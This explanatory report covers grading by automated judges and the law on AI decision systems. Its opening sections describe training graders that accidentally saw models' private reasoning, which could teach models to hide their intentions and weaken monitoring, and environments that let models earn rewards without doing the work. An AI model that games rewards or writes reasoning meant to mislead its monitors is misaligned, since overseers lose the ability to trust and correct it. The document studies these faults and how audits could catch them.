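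Anthropic's experience with CORE-Bench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce published research, shows why someone has to question the graders. The company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent. A researcher there then found several faults, including a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the team fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, it scored 95 percent. Anthropic's rule is not to trust a score until "someone" has looked into the details and read some transcripts. The rule is sound, but a company that adopts it should name that person. People who believe in a product also tend to notice when its score is too low, and they may be less curious about a score that is too high.

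### When the graders could see the reasoning

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of the judges that supply reward signals had accidentally been shown models' private reasoning. Many AI models write out this reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If a judge can see the reasoning, training may teach the model to write whatever earns a better score, making the reasoning less useful as evidence. Showing it to the judges also went against OpenAI's own policy. In the terms used for the kettle company, the fault was in the rule on what the judge is shown.

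In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a technical error in training. The model had trained in many environments, each a set of tasks with code to score the attempts, and in some of them the error let the scoring code see the model's reasoning. It affected about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training episodes, or attempts at a task, all in office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small number of science and mathematics environments. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

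The company later found more sources of the leak. In its August report, which the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company admits it had believed almost all the sources were gone. It estimated that the leak affected 5.1 percent of the episodes used to train Mythos Preview, 0.2 percent of those for Opus 4.6, and 2.7 percent of those for the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The 5.1 percent is lower than April's 8 percent, perhaps because it counts only episodes the company trained on. According to thezvi, Anthropic now believes the leak substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through the model's reasoning.

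Anthropic has since tried to fix the process as well as the individual faults. Webull reports that new controls are meant to reduce the leak to below 0.1 percent of episodes. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that in April the company also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and reviewed the environments. Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use, including broken tasks, wrong settings and ways for a model to earn rewards without doing the work.

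OpenAI found its own fault by building a system to detect this kind of grading automatically and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the company's findings. ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning.) For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of episodes. OpenAI concluded that the harm was probably small because seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and a measure of how well the models' reasoning reveals their behavior stayed fairly constant through the affected training. The company also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

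### What an outside reviewer could add

Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, saw a draft of OpenAI's post before publication. Its reviewer mostly agreed with the company and thought the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. But the tests could have missed a small effect. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two versions of the graders that didn't see it agreed with each other. If those two versions disagreed 3 percent of the time, the comparison could not rule out a 1 percent effect, which might still matter over a very large amount of training.

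OpenAI revised its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions, but it did not reveal how much training was involved. That amount is commercially sensitive, and Redwood Research considered it the most important missing fact. The reviewer concluded that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively. By the bank regulators' standard, the review was only a partial challenge. The reviewer had the expertise and independence, but could see only what OpenAI chose to share and could influence the company only because it had asked for the review.

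Redwood Research was harsher about Anthropic. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says the company had already found a separate leak in Opus 4.6, which affected under 0.01 percent of samples, and should have changed its process then. It adds that these incidents may not be typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company did not rely much on models' written reasoning in its safety case.

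Redwood Research also offers an explanation, which it labels as wild speculation and for which it had no inside evidence. Many groups may have been building environments in parallel, with nobody directly responsible for checking that all of them had avoided the mistake. A different failure that Anthropic described in August gives the general idea some support. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had been wrongly configured for several generations of models without anyone noticing, and the company listed poor communication between teams among the causes. This doesn't show that the same thing happened with the graders.

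### How many episodes to read

Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received would probably have exposed the 8 percent fault. If a share *f* of episodes has the fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* episodes includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* = 0.08 and *n* = 100, the chance of missing the fault is 0.92 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 1 in 4,000. The audit works much less well for rarer faults:

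| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random episodes include it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | 99.98% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18% |
| Earlier fault in Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | At most 1% |

These figures hold only if the reader recognizes the fault, so someone has to tell her that graders should not see the reasoning. If she recognized it only half the times she saw it, she would still have about a 98 percent chance of catching the 8 percent fault.

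The figures for Opus 4.6 weaken part of Redwood Research's criticism. Redwood estimated that a few hours' work on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have revealed the error in time to protect Mythos Preview. If only about 0.2 percent of Opus 4.6's episodes were affected, a random sample of 100 would probably have missed the error, and Anthropic would have needed to read about 1,500 for a 95 percent chance of finding it. The August estimates are lower bounds, so fewer might have been enough. The criticism is much stronger for Mythos Preview. For a rarer fault, affecting one in 10,000 episodes, the same chance would require about 30,000 episodes, more than anyone will read.

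Instead of reading episodes at random, a reader could check one from each environment. The leak came from the code of particular environments, so if it affected every episode in a faulty one, this check would find it, however rarely training used that environment. Redwood Research also proposes changing only the reasoning in a finished episode and scoring it again. If the score changes by more than its usual variation, the grader must be able to see the reasoning. A computer can repeat this test on thousands of episodes. The group guesses that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks to build. Someone would then have to be responsible for it, with the authority to keep any team's environment out of training until it had passed.

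## What the law asks of those who build and use a judge

A company that authorizes someone to stop a faulty grader can withdraw that authority when a deadline approaches. The law makes some duties compulsory, but only for relatively few automated judges, mostly those that assess people. Most of these rules don't apply to the kettle company's judge, because it assesses replies. The company would have many more legal duties if it used the same model to sort job applications.

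### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its duties only to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate what students have learned and those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system (or has one developed) and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A firm that sells a marking engine to a school is the provider, and the school is the deployer.

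The provider has to manage risk throughout the engine's life. Before selling the engine, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to students' rights, reduce them, and test the engine against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The engine must record events automatically, and the provider must state in the instructions for schools how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail. After the sale, the provider has to keep collecting data on how the engine performs. If the provider has reason to think the engine breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the engine, and tell the schools. The provider also needs a written framework setting out the responsibilities of its managers and staff, which could look much like the kettle company's table of owners.

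The school has to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A reviewer with 24 seconds for each item would probably not qualify. The school must also monitor the engine, and if it finds a risk to students' rights, it must tell the provider and stop using the engine. It has to tell students that the engine helps decide their marks, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

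The Act's main omission is the correction of past verdicts. A provider that fixes a faulty engine in June has no express duty to rescore the essays the engine marked in May. A student can ask the school to explain the engine's part in a decision that significantly affects her, but the explanation doesn't change her mark. Six months of logs may also be too little, since a small monthly check can take about five months to reveal a modest decline.

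A system on the high-risk list is exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a preparatory task. The Act's introduction also mentions software that checks a teacher's finished marks against her usual pattern and flags inconsistencies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, still requires a provider that relies on this exception to document its reasons before it markets the system. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so it probably excludes most software that scores job applicants.

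### A school that writes its own criterion

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article in its current form.

Suppose a school in Dublin subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to mark every paper in the history final against a teacher's criterion. The supplier never offered the chatbot for marking exams, so the school has given it a purpose on the high-risk list and has probably become the provider. The school would then have to write technical documentation, assess whether the system complies with the Act, and monitor it, much as a commercial seller would.

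Whether writing a criterion makes the school a provider can depend on what the supplier wrote in its instructions and advertisements. If the school had bought a marking engine with a box for the teacher's criterion, and had filled in the box as instructed, it would still be a deployer, even if the criterion was bad. If the chatbot's supplier had advertised it for marking exams, marking would already be one of the chatbot's intended purposes, and the supplier should have the provider's duties.

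When a customer becomes the provider, the original supplier normally has to cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A school that overlooked this statement would have the provider's duties but little of the information needed to perform them. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as a "distributed yet coordinated governance system" that relies on compulsory exchanges of information. That description may be fair where everyone uses a system as its supplier intended, but it doesn't fit the Dublin school's position. The rule may still be reasonable, because it gives schools a strong reason to buy a product designed for marking.

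### The delay to December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies to the school yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the delay covers AI used in employment and education. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring after sale, so providers could have as little as three months to apply it.

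A provider that lawfully markets an engine before the deadline can go on selling the same type and model after it, without new obligations, until it significantly changes the design. This gives the provider a reason to launch in November 2027 and then leave the engine unchanged, even if a better model becomes available. People will probably dispute whether replacing the underlying language model is a significant change. It arguably should count as one, since a new version can reverse many verdicts.

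Two smaller provisions apply sooner. Organizations that provide or use AI systems of any kind must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee any particular level. The amending regulation also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. An employer could use such data to test its judge on different groups of applicants, but this provision doesn't require it to.

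### The SCHUFA judgment

Until December 2027, applicants in the EU depend more on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents.

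On December 7, 2023, in Case C-634/21, known as SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice rejected the argument that a scoring company falls outside this article because it only supplies a number. The company's customer could also try to avoid the article by shifting responsibility to the scoring company. It would say that it only followed an expert score, and that the decision wasn't solely automated because an employee signed the letter.

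SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

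The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when another party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal were a decision, the woman couldn't demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the lender would generally be unable to give one.

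Hiring software can work in a similar way. Suppose a supplier scores applicants from 0 to 100, and an employer rejects nearly everyone below 60 without reading their applications. On the Court's reasoning, the supplier can't avoid responsibility by calling the score advice, because the employer's reliance on it makes it a decision. The employer is also responsible, since it chose to rely on the score and has its own duties under the GDPR.

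The judgment concerned credit, so its effect on hiring is less certain. SCHUFA decides how to calculate its scores, whereas a software supplier may process applicants' data only on the employer's instructions. In that case the employer is probably responsible under Article 22. The Court also gave no figure for how strongly a customer must rely on a score. A recruiter who reads every application and often departs from the score has a good argument that the decision is hers. That argument would probably be weak if she approved 600 scores a day without reading the applications.

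### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering a similar defense under different laws. Derek Mobley is an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications, and was rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50. Another job that he didn't get closely matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

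Federal discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define an employer to include its agents. Lin reasoned that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants, and that this is true whether a person or a program performs it.

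Lin contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The order doesn't settle whether the supplier of a general-purpose language model is an agent when an employer writes a criterion and has the model apply it to résumés. The model does more than a spreadsheet, but its supplier may not know that anyone is using it for hiring.

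Like the Court of Justice, Lin was concerned about a gap in liability. She imagined a vendor knowingly selling a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor could not be liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be.

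She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. The claims she allowed to continue allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024). In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but the order doesn't prevent private lawsuits like this one.

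### What the court has not decided

At that stage the court had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. The order therefore establishes that a supplier can be liable as an agent in this court, but leaves open whether Workday is. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. The order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) left Workday free to argue later, with evidence, that the applicants' situations are too different for a joint case.

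In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday could be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, even if the plaintiffs have not first proved a case against its customers. The next month, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

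On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of 15,000 and to reject wider classes that it says would include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that both requests will be heard on March 9, 2027. Until then, the group remains provisionally in place.

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, whether Workday acted as its customers' agent, or how many of the 15,000 its tools scored. Workday argues that there is no evidence that they scored the overwhelming majority. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features did no harm, because most applicants receive rejection or silence from most employers. A better test would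 compare rejection rates for similar applicants with and without the features.

The problem of many hands has also made it hard for the plaintiffs to get data for such a test. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because its contracts gave it no right to obtain the data on demand. But some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

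The magistrate judge also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday says in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups, but outsiders cannot check that statement against the results. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. That is sensible advice for a likely defendant, but it would keep the best evidence about an automated judge from the people it evaluates.

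Legislators can block part of the defense without waiting for the courts. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1, 2026, a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

### The Product Liability Directive

People who suffer injury or damage may have a claim under product liability law instead. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

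A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. If this defense applied fully to software, it would excuse defects that the maker introduced after the sale. The directive removes it for defects that come from updates under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a supplier launches a judge of medical advice in January 2027 and replaces its model in March, and the new version begins to approve dangerous doses, the supplier can't defend itself by showing that the January version was sound. A customer that substantially modifies the judge outside the supplier's control can itself be liable as a manufacturer.

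The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, the harms that automated judges most often cause. An applicant who loses a job can't claim under it, nor can a student who loses a university place or the customer who wants her kettle refunded.

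If the judge had approved a reply telling the customer that a scorched plug was safe, and her kitchen had burned down, the directive would cover that kind of damage. She would still have to show that defective software caused the fire, which could be difficult because the directive does not treat information itself as a product. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some other claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

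### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a bias audit before anyone complains. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen job candidates, or employees for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law binds the user of the tool, not its supplier, although suppliers often arrange the audits.

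The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, so it would not address two of Mobley's three original claims. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although anyone who sues could use it as evidence.

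A good impact ratio doesn't show that the verdicts are right, either. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample, yet it would reject good and bad candidates at the same rate. The auditor would need reference labels to discover this, which the law does not require.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. We can't infer that the rest broke the law. Some may use no such tool, and the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its tool doesn't meet this definition, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it was right.

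Enforcement has been weak as well. The city department responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 a day for each violation, which could become expensive over a year, but a company has little reason to worry about the penalty if it expects no inspection.

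### Judges that fall outside these rules

| Judge | AI Act's high-risk duties, from December 2027 | GDPR's rule on automated decisions | Product Liability Directive | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies about kettles | No | Normally no | Only for injury, or damage to private property or data | No |
| School exams | Usually | Possibly, if the mark has significant effects | Not for a lost mark or university place | No |
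| Job applications | Usually | Yes, if nobody really reviews the verdicts | Not for a lost job | Yes, in New York City, if the verdict carries enough weight |
| Model behavior during training | No | Normally no | Only through harm done by the finished product | No |

These four rules mainly cover automated judges that assess people, and whether they apply depends on location. None of them covers the Texas scoring engine, and the American bank guidance doesn't cover the kettle judge either.

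The AI Act applies even less to judges used only inside a laboratory. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company training a commercial product might not qualify for that exemption, but another covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Even without an exemption, a judge that scores a model's behavior isn't on the Act's high-risk list.

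The Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a faulty grader could be relevant to that duty if it made the finished model more dangerous. But its rules for high-risk systems would not have required Anthropic or OpenAI to check whether their graders could see a model's private reasoning.

Ordinary law still protects some of the people affected. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's false statement that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. A small-claims decision from Canada binds few other courts, but under the same reasoning the kettle customer could claim against the company without working out whether the model, the criterion or the reviewer was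 at fault.

### What contracts can add

A contract can give the kettle company some of what the law does not. The supplier could promise to announce changes to the model, keep a pinned version available for a year, and help rescore replies after a fault. The company could also secure the right to test the model and keep the logs. These terms would give the engineer more of the information he needs, and give the company a claim against the supplier if an unannounced change caused damage.

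This remedy depends on bargaining power. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a shop with five employees will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract, which may disclaim most liability. The AI Act will help a little from December 2027, when the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components will need a written agreement on information and technical access, but this requirement won't apply to the kettle judge.

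A contract also can't remove duties owed to other people. An employer doesn't escape discrimination law by delegating its hiring, and the Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers from excluding their liability to an injured person. The supplier can agree to reimburse the employer if an applicant wins a claim, but this doesn't change the applicant's rights.

The people judged usually have no part in these agreements, which can hurt them. In the Workday contracts, for example, terms about who controls applicants' data decided which company had to produce it in court. An employer and its supplier could agree to keep each applicant's score and the version of the judge that produced it, and to give her both on request. The employer would also have to promise this to applicants in its job advertisements, because they may be unable to enforce a promise made only between the two companies.
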